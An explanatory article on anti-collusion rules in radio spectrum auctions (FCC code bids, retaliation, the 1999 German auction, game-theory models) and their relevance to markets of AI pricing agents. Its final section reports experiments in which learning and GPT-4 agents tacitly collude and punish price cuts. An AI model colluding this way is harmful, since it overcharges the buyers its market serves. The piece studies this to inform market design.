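# Anti-collusion rules from radio spectrum auctions and their use in markets of AI agents

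## How spectrum auctions and markets of AI agents work

In a spectrum auction, a government sells licences to use particular radio frequencies, mostly for mobile phone service, to the firms that bid the most. The US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has held such auctions since 1994. It previously assigned licences through hearings and lotteries, as *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) recounts. Auctions raise money (the FCC's 2008 sale in the 700 MHz band brought in about $19 billion) and tend to place licences with the firms that value them most. Both results depend on the bidders competing. If the bidders share out the licences among themselves, the government loses revenue and some licences go to firms that value them less. Anti-collusion rules are the parts of an auction's design and the surrounding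 law that make such sharing harder.

Designers of markets for AI agents face a similar problem. An agent here is a program that buys, sells or sets prices for a person or firm, its principal. Agents that interact repeatedly can settle on prices that hurt the buyers or sellers they trade with, sometimes without exchanging messages. Regulators have a long record of trying anti-collusion rules on human bidders in spectrum auctions. How useful that record is for markets of agents depends on how similar the two settings are.

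### The simultaneous ascending auction

The economists Milgrom, Wilson and McAfee proposed the simultaneous ascending auction, the FCC's format for the 1994 sale, according to *Welfare and Rationality Guarantees for the Simultaneous Multiple-Round Ascending Auction* (2015). This format sells many licences at once, in rounds, and stays open on all of them until no one raises any bid. After each round, the highest bid on a licence becomes the standing high bid. The bidder who placed it, called the standing high bidder, would win the licence if the auction stopped then. A new bid must beat the standing high bid by a minimum increment, which was typically 5, 10 or 15 per cent in the 1996–97 auction that Cramton and Schwartz studied in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (1999).

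With only these rules, a bidder could sit still, watch the others and join at the end. The FCC's activity rule makes waiting costly. Each licence has a size in bidding units, which reflects the population it covers and its bandwidth. A bidder's activity in a round is the total size of the licences on which it either was already the standing high bidder or places a bid. Its eligibility is the quantity it may still bid for, and the starting amount depends partly on its down payment. Bajari and Yeo give the formula:

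eligibility next round = the smaller of (eligibility now) and (activity now ÷ required share)

The FCC raised the required share as an auction went on, for instance from 60 to 80 and then 95 per cent in the 1995–96 sale.

Suppose two firms, Alpha and Beta, bid for two licences, North and South, of 10 units each. Each firm starts with 20 units of eligibility. Bidding opens at $100,000, the minimum increment is 10 per cent and the required share is 80 per cent.

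| Round | New bids | Standing high bid, North | Standing high bid, South | Eligibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpha $110,000 on each; Beta $100,000 on each | Alpha, $110,000 | Alpha, $110,000 | Alpha 20, Beta 20 |
| 2 | Beta $121,000 on South | Alpha, $110,000 | Beta, $121,000 | Alpha 20, Beta 12.5 |
| 3 | None | Alpha, $110,000 | Beta, $121,000 | The auction closes |

In round 2 Beta makes the lowest bid the rules allow on South and gives up on North. Its activity is 10 units, so its eligibility falls to 12.5 units (10 ÷ 0.8), and it can never again compete for both licences. Alpha places no bid in that round but keeps its full eligibility, because it entered the round as standing high bidder on both. In round 3 Alpha could retake South for $133,100, but neither it nor anyone else bids, and the auction closes with Alpha and Beta winning one licence each.

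### Explicit collusion, tacit collusion and demand reduction

Alpha may have stopped bidding because South is worth less than $133,100 to it, in which case the auction worked as intended. But suppose each licence is worth $200,000 to each firm. Then Alpha has let South go for far less than it would have paid, and we can't tell why from the bids alone.

One possible reason is demand reduction, which means bidding for less than one wants to keep the price low on what one wins. Bajari and Yeo note that, unlike tacit collusion, this takes no coordination, so Alpha can decide to do it alone. If Alpha stops, it earns $90,000 on North. If it keeps bidding, Beta will bid on whichever licence is cheaper, both prices will climb towards $200,000, and Alpha's profit will disappear. Cramton and Schwartz describe a more extreme case, in which two bidders want two identical items and the price rises from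 zero until they demand only two items in total. Under fairly standard assumptions about what the bidders believe, each does best to cut its demand to one item immediately, and the seller earns nothing.

In tacit collusion, firms coordinate on better prices through observed behaviour and the threat of punishment, without a stated agreement. For example, Alpha reads Beta's retreat from North as an offer to divide the market, and expects Beta to bid up North if Alpha goes after South. Some bidders in real spectrum auctions made such offers and threats plain, using code bids whose last digits named a licence and retaliatory bids on a rival's licences. In explicit collusion, firms coordinate through an agreement they have communicated about, such as in a phone call between Alpha and Beta the week before the auction.

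Under Cramton and Schwartz's working definition, two bidders with overlapping interests collude if they agree to allocate licences so that each wins one at a price more than a bid increment below what the other would pay. They note that the legal definition is different. The law usually covers only explicit collusion. The anti-cartel provision of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, requires an agreement between independent actors. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp calls this requirement a major obstacle to acting against small groups of sellers who get cartel-like results without an agreement. In a 2015 case about text-message prices, Judge Richard Posner held that tacit collusion does not violate the Act and "probably shouldn't be" a violation, as quoted by the law firm Winston & Strawn. The law is even less able to reach demand reduction, because a firm decides on it alone. The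 FCC's own rule bars applicants from discussing or disclosing their bidding strategies, but it too concerns communication.

Software has reopened the argument over whether tacit collusion should be lawful. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, explains that it is lawful because no workable rule could forbid it without catching innocent conduct, and argues that this reasoning fails for algorithms. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion on the assumption that people find it difficult and unstable, which may not hold for AI agents. The paper also sets out the counterarguments that stricter treatment of AI agents could distort competition if executives may watch the market and respond to it, and that laboratory results may overstate how long collusion would last among many firms in a changing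 market. Since January 2026, California has outlawed the use or distribution of a "common pricing algorithm", a term that the law firm Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* describes as broadly defined. Elsewhere, the courts will not deal with most tacit collusion, so whoever writes the rules of the market still has to.

### When tacit collusion can last

Any party to a tacit arrangement can earn more today by breaking it. The arrangement lasts only if the later loss outweighs that gain, and a standard model from game theory puts a number on the comparison. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use it for pricing agents. Let C be a firm's profit per period while both firms collude, D its profit in the period when it deviates, and N its profit under ordinary competition. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one dollar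 of profit next period. Suppose that after any deviation both firms compete for ever. A firm that keeps to the plan earns C in every period, worth C/(1 − d) in total. A firm that deviates earns D once and N from then on, worth D + dN/(1 − d). Keeping to the plan pays if

d ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

With D = 9, C = 5 and N = 1, the threshold is (9 − 5)/(9 − 1) = 0.5. At d = 0.5, keeping to the agreement and deviating from it are each worth 10. At d = 0.9, keeping to it is worth 50 and deviating is worth 18.

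A discount factor threshold of 0.5 is easy to meet, because it corresponds to an interest rate of 100 per cent per period (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003, *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission). Collusion is harder to sustain with more competitors, because each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and has more to gain by undercutting. In the report's basic model, the threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.67 for three.

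Meeting the threshold makes collusion possible, but to achieve it firms also need a shared plan, a way to detect deviations and a credible punishment. Theory does not predict which of many possible arrangements an industry will settle on, if any, as Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge. Keppo and colleagues show that if a rival notices a deviation only with probability r, the threshold becomes (D − C)/((D − C) + r(C − N)). With the numbers above, it stays at 0.5 if the rival notices every deviation and rises to 0.8 if the rival notices one in four. The punishment must cost the deviator more than it gained by deviating, and the rival must still want to carry it out when the time comes.

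The early FCC auctions easily met the last two conditions. The FCC published every bid with the bidder's name after each round. Any new bid also kept the whole auction open, so a bidder harmed by a rival's bid could always respond in another round if it had eligibility left.

### Learning agents and LLM agents

A learning agent is a program that adjusts its bids or prices in response to the rewards it receives. The type best known from experiments, the Q-learning agent, keeps a table scoring each price it might charge in each recent market situation. It usually picks the price with the best score, occasionally tries another, and updates the score based on the resulting profit. It can learn to cooperate with other agents without being instructed to. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of auction theory and related fields, concludes that collusion among such agents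 arises from the learning process itself, and that the classical tests of whether an auction resists coalitions of bidders do not account for it.

An LLM agent uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to make decisions based on written instructions. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, each agent receives a text every period that states its role, its costs, the weight to place on future profits, the plan it wrote last time and up to 100 rounds of market history. It returns a price, a reason and a new plan. The model itself does not change, so anything the agent learns is kept in that text. Unlike a Q-learning agent, an LLM agent can at least read a rule against collusion, which gives a market designer another way to try to prevent it. The principal also chooses d by writing the agent's time horizon into the instructions.

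Researchers compare outcomes with a collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that agents capture. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) gives the usual formula, which goes back to work by Calvano and colleagues in 2020:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means competitive profit, and 1 means the profit of a single monopolist. A negative value means the agents earned less than competitors would. The index measures an outcome and does not prove intent. Some papers, including *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), use prices instead of profits, and the two versions can differ widely. In the test market of Keppo and colleagues, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. If both agents charge $1.80, their index is about 0.9 on profits but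 only 0.73 on prices, because profit rises only slowly as the price nears the monopoly level.

### Markets in which agents trade

In a procurement auction, the buyer invites bids and the cheapest sellers win. Wholesale electricity markets work in much this way, with power producers bidding to supply electricity. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) simulates producers that use learning algorithms to set their bids. A double auction matches offers from buyers and sellers, as a stock exchange does. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a small one with five LLM buyers, five LLM sellers and a chat channel for the sellers. Under posted prices, each seller names a price and customers decide whether to buy. Most research on pricing algorithms studies this setting. In advertising auctions, while a web page loads, software bids for the chance to show an advertisement to a particular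 person. Agents can also haggle one to one. In Project Deal, which *BazaarBench* (2026) discusses, they traded real goods on their users' behalf.

Some companies already use software to set prices. German petrol stations used pricing algorithms before LLM agents existed, and Delta Airlines has announced that generative AI sets part of its domestic fares. Markets with agents on both sides are newer. On 30 June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where AI agents hire one another and settle payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers, in the United Kingdom on 24 November 2026. The Competition and Markets Authority, the national competition and consumer regulator, wrote in the *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that similar products are likely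 to follow within months and that existing consumer law applies to them.

### How the two settings differ

Spectrum auctions are rare and have a definite end. The FCC's 1995–96 auction closed after 184 rounds over about five months. Its 255 qualified bidders were firms that the regulator could identify, and they had paid deposits before bidding. A market of AI agents may have no final round. According to *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), it can also run at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. A new agent is another copy of a program, so creating a new identity takes almost no money or effort unless the market requires it.

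Frequent, continuing interaction makes it easier for agents to collude. Ivaldi and colleagues show that firms sustain collusion more easily the more often they meet, and cannot sustain it tacitly if they never expect to meet again. If a firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents today and meets its rival in an auction every seven years, the discount factor between meetings is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 0.48, just under the threshold of 0.5 in the example above. If the two reset their prices daily, it is 0.9997. The threat of retaliation in the next spectrum auction is therefore weak, which gave bidders good reason to signal and punish between rounds of the same auction. Agents in a continuous market don't have to wait years to retaliate, but if a principal tells its agent to care only about today's profit, d is close to zero however often the agents meet.

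Making it easy for agents to enter a market under new identities undermines collusion but also weakens enforcement. Newcomers compete away the profit that colluders hoped to protect. Replacing a colluding partner can also disrupt collusion. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion*, two colluding LLM agents stayed within the collusive price band in all 30 periods observed when both remained, but in only 9 of 30 after a new agent replaced one of them, though prices then rose rather than fell. Enforcement is harder because a banned agent can return under another name, and one principal can pose as several independent bidders. The FCC's application process and down payments guard against much of this, and an agent market would have to build the equivalent. OKX's marketplace has a partial equivalent in its persistent reputations (Ramesh, 2026, *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can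 hire each other*). A lasting reputation makes an agent easier to hold to account, but also easier for a colluding partner to recognise and punish.

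## What bidders did in spectrum auctions and how it was found

The best-documented signalling between bidders took place in the FCC auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. The FCC divided the country into 493 markets and offered three licences in each, one in each of the frequency blocks D, E and F. There were 1,479 licences in total and 153 registered bidders. All firms could bid on D and E, but only small firms could bid on F, where they received discounts and cheap government credit. Cramton and Schwartz considered this auction especially suitable for a study of collusion because it had many small markets for bidders to divide and competition was light.

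The rules also gave bidders a way to send messages. A bid could be any whole number of dollars above the minimum, and each market had a number from 1 to 493. The last three digits added very little to the price of a bid of several hundred thousand dollars, so a bidder could use them to name a market. The rival would see the message when the FCC published the round's bids.

### Threats with and without a code

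Between rounds 46 and 59 two telephone companies, USWest and McLeod, bid against each other for the D licence in Rochester, Minnesota, and drove the price from $568,000 to $875,000. In round 59 USWest also bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, which McLeod had held without challenge since bidding $287,000 in round 24. Most bids in the auction were in exact thousands of dollars (Klemperer 2002, *What Really Matters in Auction Design*), so the 378 was easy to notice. It was Rochester's market number, and it linked the Waterloo bid to the contest in Rochester.

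McLeod took Waterloo back in the next round for $345,000 and bid on Rochester again in round 62, offering $963,000. In round 64 USWest raised Rochester to $1,059,000 and bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, Iowa, where McLeod's bid of $56,000 had also stood since round 24. McLeod bid $69,000 to retake Marshalltown and never bid on Rochester again. During the same few rounds USWest punished McLeod on three more Iowa licences.

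Klemperer notes that these punishments cost USWest nothing, because McLeod then outbid it on the Iowa licences. A bidder that punishes a rival this way risks being left with a licence it never wanted if the rival doesn't bid again. The best target is therefore a licence that the rival wants and holds at a low price, with nobody else bidding. Some bidders reduced the risk further by placing a code bid and then withdrawing it, which got the rival's attention but let it recover the licence at its old price.

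NorthCoast sent its message without using the code. It and NextWave were competing for the F licence in Canton, Ohio, and in round 160 NextWave took the lead with $861,000. In round 161 NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, rather than responding in Canton. NextWave had held Harrisburg at $1,217,000 since round 56. NextWave recovered Harrisburg for $1,473,000, and in round 163 NorthCoast bid $947,011 for Canton and won it. The "011" was only NorthCoast's signature, which it put on many bids. NextWave could work out the message from the timing and the bidder's name. The FCC later introduced click-box bidding, which stops bidders from choosing the digits, but this would not have prevented NorthCoast's tactic. Anonymous bidding would at least have hidden who was bidding against whom.

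Mercury used codes more heavily than USWest. Its best-known opponent was High Plains, a small company that wanted the F licences in two neighbouring Texas markets, Lubbock (market 264) and Amarillo (market 013). High Plains had been the standing high bidder in Amarillo since round 68, and Mercury had not bid there. In Lubbock, both companies were bidding against a third, which stopped in round 114. Mercury started using codes three rounds later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1998), filed when the department took Mercury to court, lists the bids that followed.

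| Round | Bidder | Licence | Bid | Market named in the last digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Mercury | Lubbock | $1,375,013 | Amarillo |
| 118 | High Plains | Lubbock | $1,513,100 | |
| 119 | Mercury | Lubbock | $1,664,000 | |
| 120 | High Plains | Lubbock | $1,830,101 | |
| 121 | Mercury | Amarillo | $1,615,264 | Lubbock |
| 122 | High Plains | Amarillo | $1,777,101 | |
| 123 | Mercury | Lubbock | $1,922,013 | Amarillo |
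| 124 | High Plains | Lubbock | $2,114,100 | |
| 125 | Mercury | Amarillo | $1,866,264 | Lubbock |
| 126 | High Plains | Amarillo | $2,053,100 | |
| 127 | Mercury | Lubbock | $2,326,013 | Amarillo |

After round 127, High Plains made no more bids for the Lubbock licence and Mercury made no more for Amarillo. The department read the Amarillo code on a Lubbock bid as a warning that Mercury would attack Amarillo if High Plains kept bidding for Lubbock. It read the Lubbock code on an Amarillo bid as an explanation of the attack and an offer to end it. By the time this bidding stopped, the two attacks had raised the price of Amarillo by more than $437,000.

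The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1998) alleges that when High Plains stopped bidding for the F licence in Lubbock, it was still willing to pay more than Mercury's last bid. The auction records support this. High Plains later bought the E licence in Lubbock for $2.38 million, without the discount and credit that came with F licences. Cramton and Schwartz estimate that those benefits were worth about half the price, so High Plains should have been willing to bid up to about $4.76 million for the F licence, which Mercury won for $2.33 million.

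### How Cramton and Schwartz searched the bids

A bid on a rival's licence may be retaliation, but the U.S. Department of Justice lists several innocent explanations. The bidder may have wanted the licence earlier and held back, changed its business plan, spotted a bargain, or needed to bid on something to preserve its eligibility. A code removes most of the doubt, both for the rival and for an investigator. To find retaliatory bids that carried no code, Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the department on collusive bidding in the FCC's auctions, had to define what retaliation looks like in the data.

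They wrote a program that treated each of the 23,157 bids as possible retaliation and discarded any that failed one of three tests. First, the bidder must not have bid on any block in the same market during the previous ten rounds, since it might then have wanted the licence. Second, the bidder needed a motive, so the company it displaced as standing high bidder must have displaced it on some other licence within the previous two rounds. Third, the bidder must have bid on that other licence within two rounds of the suspected retaliation, so that the displaced company could tell what the retaliation was for.

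USWest's bid on Waterloo in round 59 and NorthCoast's bid on Harrisburg both pass each test. USWest had shown no recent interest in Waterloo, McLeod had outbid it in Rochester one round earlier, and it bid on Rochester again in the same round that it bid on Waterloo.

In rounds 10 to 40 the program picked out 1,397 bids, too many to mean much while bidders were still moving around freely. Cramton and Schwartz set these aside because few real contests ended so early. They examined by hand the 559 bids it picked out from round 40 onwards. They rejected a case if the bidder punished once without success and never followed up, or if a third company had recently been bidding on the punished licence, since the punishment then had little force. They rejected uncoded bids where the two companies were fighting over several markets at once. They also rejected some uncoded bids that had worked immediately,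 because a single bid followed by a retreat could be a coincidence.

Coded bids were easier to find. Cramton and Schwartz searched the whole auction for bids whose last digits matched a market number. They excluded 1,551 bids that ended in 1, which could have referred to market 001 (Aberdeen, South Dakota) but were more likely attempts to beat a rival's round number by a dollar.

The search left 37 bouts of signalling, where one bout can include several bids on several licences. Bidders used codes in 23 bouts and uncoded retaliation in the other 14. Cramton and Schwartz counted a bout as successful if the signalling bidder placed the winning bid on the licence it wanted within five rounds of retaliating. By that standard, 19 bouts succeeded, 12 with codes and 7 without.

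About half of the threats succeeded, whether or not they carried a code, which suggests that codes added little. But the comparison is weak because the hand check excluded the uncoded threats that worked fastest. AT&T's behaviour is better evidence that bidders could manage without codes. AT&T used a code in round 20 to drive Powertel out of Birmingham, Alabama, and after that retaliated only with ordinary-looking bids. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that a company of its size had too much to lose by attracting the FCC's attention.

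Six bidders started 32 of the 37 bouts: Mercury and OPCSE with eight each, NorthCoast with five, AT&T and USWest with four each, and 21Century with three. The total of 37 is probably too low, because Cramton and Schwartz discarded many doubtful cases. Their confirmed cases rest on circumstantial evidence, and they do not claim to know what any bidder intended.

### The puzzle in the prices

Cramton and Schwartz estimated how much money the government lost because of successful signals. They used the 473 markets in which nobody had won a licence by signalling to estimate how a licence's price depended on the market's population, its growth, the early competition for the licence and the prices of licences for the same area in earlier auctions. They used this to predict what the licences won by signalling would have sold for without the signals. The predictions exceeded the actual prices by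 a total of $17.5 million with one statistical method and $12.3 million with another. More than half of the shortfall came from one licence, in Seattle.

A cruder estimate gave a similar answer. Bidders paid $30 million for the licences they won by signalling. If each contest had gone on for another two increments of 10 per cent, the government would have received about $6 million more, and with another six increments about $23 million more. Retaliation offset part of this loss by raising the price of the punished licences, which brought in an extra $5.5 million. The auction raised over $2 billion, so even the highest estimate is little more than 1 per cent of the revenue.

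The six main signallers did far better than these sums imply. They won 476 licences (about 40 per cent of the spectrum, weighted by population covered) and paid much less than other bidders for D and E licences. The table gives prices per person covered.

| Licences and comparison | Six signalling bidders | Other bidders | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and E, average paid | $2.52 | $4.34 | 42% |
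| D and E, leaving out Sprint | $2.52 | $3.58 | 30% |
| D and E, after controls | $3.06 | $4.41 | 31% |
| F, average paid | $1.67 | $1.65 | none |
| F, after controls | $1.23 | $1.47 | 16% |

The controls adjust for the characteristics of each market and, on D and E, for Sprint, which did not signal and paid far more than anyone else. Cramton and Schwartz report a controlled gap of 36 per cent on D and E, calculated by dividing the difference between the two prices by their midpoint. As a share of what the other bidders paid, the discount is 31 per cent. In their conclusion, they give a third figure of about 25 per cent.

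The United States had about 260 million people in 1994, and the six bidders won around 43 per cent of the D and E spectrum by population. By a rough calculation, if they had paid $1.35 more per person, the government would have received about $300 million more, over ten times the highest estimate of the direct loss.

Selection bias partly explains the mismatch. A bidder has no need to threaten a rival who isn't competing with it, so signals appear on the licences where competition is strongest and the price has already risen. By the time McLeod gave up on Rochester, the price had nearly doubled since round 46. In some of Cramton and Schwartz's regressions, F licences won by retaliation sold for about 50 per cent more than comparable licences, but this doesn't mean that retaliation raised their prices.

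A threat that works perfectly also leaves no trace. Suppose two bidders both want 20 licences, each worth $2 million to either of them. They divide 19 at $1 million each without signalling, because each expects the other to retaliate if it competes for more. They both bid on the last one until a retaliating bid settles it at $1.8 million. Compared with full competition, the seller has lost $19.2 million, nearly all of it on licences where no one signalled. An economist who uses those 19 licences to predict the price of the contested one will expect $1 million and conclude that signalling *raised* the price by $800,000. Cramton and Schwartz compare this mistake to concluding that price wars can't help an industry keep prices high because prices are low during a war.

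This makes the small direct estimates poor evidence that signalling was harmless, but it doesn't show that signalling caused the discount. Bidders chose whether to signal, and a company that is patient, or less desperate for particular licences, will pay less whether or not it threatens anyone. Such a company may also reduce its demand early. Leaving out Sprint cuts the average discount on D and E from 42 to 30 per cent, which shows how much one bidder's needs can matter. The regressions treat 493 markets as separate observations, but the result depends heavily on the strategies of a few firms, and AT&T alone won 223 of the signallers' 476 licences.

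Cramton and Schwartz say that the F licences attracted much more competition. For these licences, the discount disappears in the plain averages and is smaller after controls. This difference between the blocks would be expected if signalling mattered, because threats should work best when a bidder has only one or two rivals to persuade. Demand reduction would also produce it, since a bidder gains little by holding back when a third bidder will take the licence anyway. Cramton and Schwartz conclude only that indirect losses are likely and may be large, and the data do not support a stronger claim.

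### The German auction of 1999

On 28 October 1999 the German telecommunications regulator opened a simultaneous ascending auction of ten blocks of mobile phone spectrum. Most people expected it to last for days. The bidders were the country's four mobile operators. Two of them, Mannesmann and T-Mobil, each had about 40 per cent of the market and urgently needed more capacity. The two smaller operators, E-Plus and Viag Interkom, already had more spectrum of this type than they could use.

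Mannesmann opened with bids of DM 18.18 million per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and DM 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. A new bid had to beat the old one by at least 10 per cent, and 18.18 plus 10 per cent is almost exactly 20. T-Mobil could therefore take the first five blocks at the price Mannesmann was offering for the other five. It did so in round 2 and did not bid on blocks 6 to 10. Nobody bid in round 3, and the auction ended. According to Klemperer, one of T-Mobil's managers said the companies had no agreement but T-Mobil had interpreted Mannesmann's first bid as an offer.

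*Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter, 2001) gives the same bids per block, as DM 36.36 million and DM 40 million. A block was a pair of 1 MHz frequencies, one for sending and one for receiving. The tenth block was larger and cost DM 56 million. T-Mobil bid DM 40.01 million for each of its five blocks.

Klemperer treats the episode as tacit collusion, in which Mannesmann made an offer and T-Mobil knew that Mannesmann would bid up blocks 1 to 5 if T-Mobil refused. Grimm and colleagues, who had advised one of the bidders, argue that the low price can be explained without collusion. In their model, the two large companies value the blocks equally, know each other's values and gain less from each additional block. If each holds five blocks and Mannesmann takes a sixth from T-Mobil, T-Mobil does best to outbid Mannesmann on the cheapest of Mannesmann's blocks.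 Each company then holds five again, and Mannesmann has only raised the price of its own blocks. An equal split is therefore an equilibrium, because neither company can gain by departing from it.

They also studied a simpler version in which the price rises automatically and each company says how many blocks it wants. An activity rule prevents companies from increasing that number later, which helps make an equal split at the starting price the only equilibrium that survives small mistakes by the players. T-Mobil might threaten to keep the price rising until Mannesmann settles for four blocks. But if Mannesmann holds out for five, T-Mobil can end the auction at once by accepting five itself. Carrying out the threat would only get T-Mobil the same number at a higher price, so Mannesmann has no reason to believe it, and both companies cut their demand at the start.

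The two accounts overlap. Grimm and colleagues agree that Mannesmann chose its opening bids partly to signal how to divide the blocks and partly to push the price above what the small operators would pay. Their model explains why two well-informed and equal companies would stop bidding early even if neither had offered to divide the blocks. It explains less about auctions like the American one, in which hundreds of licences differed and bidders had to guess what each was worth to a rival.

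### A model of signalling between two bidders

Brusco and Lopomo (2002), in *Collusion via Signalling in Simultaneous Ascending Bid Auctions with Heterogeneous Objects*, showed that bidders can divide objects through their bids even when each knows only its own values. In the simplest case, there are two bidders and two objects. Each bidder opens with a low bid on only the object it prefers. If they have chosen different objects, both stop bidding, and each gets its favourite at the minimum price. If either later bids on the other's object, both return to ordinary competition, bidding up to their full value on each object.

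Kwasnica and Sherstyuk (2001), in *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities*, give an example with two objects, A and B, and a minimum bid of 1. Bidder 1 values A at 96 and B at 72. Bidder 2 values A at 6 and B at 54. If they compete, bidder 1 wins both objects, paying 6 for A and 54 for B, and the seller receives 60. If they follow the signalling strategy, bidder 1 opens on A, bidder 2 opens on B, and the auction ends. The seller then receives 2, and B goes to bidder 2, who values it less than bidder 1 does.

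Bidder 1 comes off worse in this case. It earns 95 from the split and would have earned 108 by competing, since bidder 2 turns out to be weak on both objects. But bidder 1 can't know that when it has to decide. It knows only that bidder 2 prefers B. Let v₁ be its value for the object it prefers and v₂ its value for the other, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that all values on the scale are equally likely. The formula in Füllbrunn (2011), in *Collusion or Sniping in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions*, then reduces to

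expected profit from competing = v₁² − v₁³/3 + v₂³/3

Because v₂ is no larger than v₁, this is at most v₁², which is never more than v₁, the profit from a split at a price of zero. Bidder 1, with values of 0.96 and 0.72, earns 0.75 on average by competing and 0.96 by splitting. Brusco and Lopomo wrote in a later paper that trying to win two objects often yields less than buying one of them cheaply.

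Bidders who prefer the same object can still collude after a short contest. In Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's second example, bidder 1 values A at 38 and B at 8, and bidder 2 values A at 36 and B at 29. Both open on A. When its price reaches 8, bidder 2 can bid 9 and hope for a profit of 27, or take B for 1 and earn 28. It switches to B, and both stop bidding. The seller receives 9, where competition would have brought 44. The bids on A show each bidder how much the other wants it, as the early rounds did in Rochester. Brusco and Lopomo find that bidders can collude even when owning both objects is worth a large extra amount, as with licences for neighbouring areas. The bidders then give up that extra value to keep prices low.

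The equilibrium fails if the rival is likely to have low values. A bidder who values both objects at the maximum of 1 earns 1 from the split. By competing for both, it earns 2 − 2m on average, where m is the average of the rival's possible values. It therefore earns more by competing if m is below one half.

Brusco and Lopomo find that the scope for collusion also narrows as the number of bidders per object grows. With three bidders and two objects, two of them can't settle on a split until the third has dropped out, and by then the price has risen to the most the third would pay.

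A fixed closing time, which the FCC's auction did not have, removes the punishment. Füllbrunn shows that each bidder then does best to signal a split early and bid its full value for both objects at the last moment, when the other bidder can no longer respond. Because both do this, prices reach the competitive level.

Real bidders may not behave as the model predicts. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk call the equilibrium extremely complex and doubt that people would reach it, because each bidder must hold the right beliefs about how the other will react. Cramton and Schwartz make a similar point about the American auction, which had many different licences and bidders with different budgets and existing networks. No division was obvious, and they think this is why bidders resorted to codes and punishments.

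Kwasnica and Sherstyuk tested the theory in the laboratory. They had groups of two or five people bid for two objects in up to 25 auctions in a row, always against the same opponents and with no communication except the bids. Pairs often colluded, and pairs who had taken part in such a session before colluded much more readily. Groups of five showed no sign of collusion. Most of the colluding pairs used signals, though often not in the way the model prescribes. When owning both objects carried a bonus, some pairs colluded in ways that only make sense if the bidders expect to meet again. In theory, one such way is to take turns buying both objects at the minimum price, which also lets the bidders collect the bonus.

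## What AI agents do in repeated markets

People in the laboratory colluded through bids alone when they met the same single opponent again and again. Most comparable experiments with AI agents make them sellers who post prices, and many use one small artificial market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In every period, all the sellers name a price at the same moment. A unit costs $1 to supply, and seller i's share of the potential customers is

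share of i = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ (1 + Σ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

The sum runs over all sellers, and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. The products differ a little, so a seller who undercuts a rival takes many of the rival's customers but never all. With two sellers and 1,000 potential customers, each seller earns $223 a period at the competitive price of $1.47 and $337 at the monopoly price of $1.92.

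### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning agents, whose table of scores depended on the prices all sellers had charged in the last period. After each period an agent updated one score with this formula:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this period + d × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the score, and d is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, d is 0.95 and both sellers charge $1.80. One seller scores two options, staying at $1.80 and cutting to $1.60, at 6,000 each. Staying earns $327, and if the best score in the next situation is 6,400, the score for staying rises to 6,061. Cutting earns $363, but if the rival tends to respond to cuts, the best score in the next situation might be only 5,400, and the score for cutting would fall to 5,924. An agent can therefore learn to avoid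 a profitable cut without any instruction about rivals.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, continuing every session until the agents' behaviour settled. Prices ended somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. If one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then returned gradually to the old price. Collusion weakened as they added sellers but remained substantial with three or four. Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the two-seller experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and found a collusion index of 0.86. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the other responded a period later with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first seller lost money overall.

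The agents needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, partly because each period updated only one score. They also had to try prices at random to fill the table of scores, which would lose a real firm profit.

### Sellers that follow written instructions

An LLM agent needs no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit but didn't mention collusion, describe the demand formula or reveal that the rival was a program. The agents could see 100 periods of prices and their own earlier notes, but could not exchange messages.

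The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other stated that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices and profits were above the competitive level under both versions, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents given the first version also answered that undercutting sells more, so they already had that information. A principal can therefore raise prices through wording that looks harmless, perhaps without meaning to.

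To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. They then went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the next period again. The agent set a substantially higher price than it had originally. This shows that the written concern affects the agent's own price, but it doesn't show whether the rival would have started a price war.

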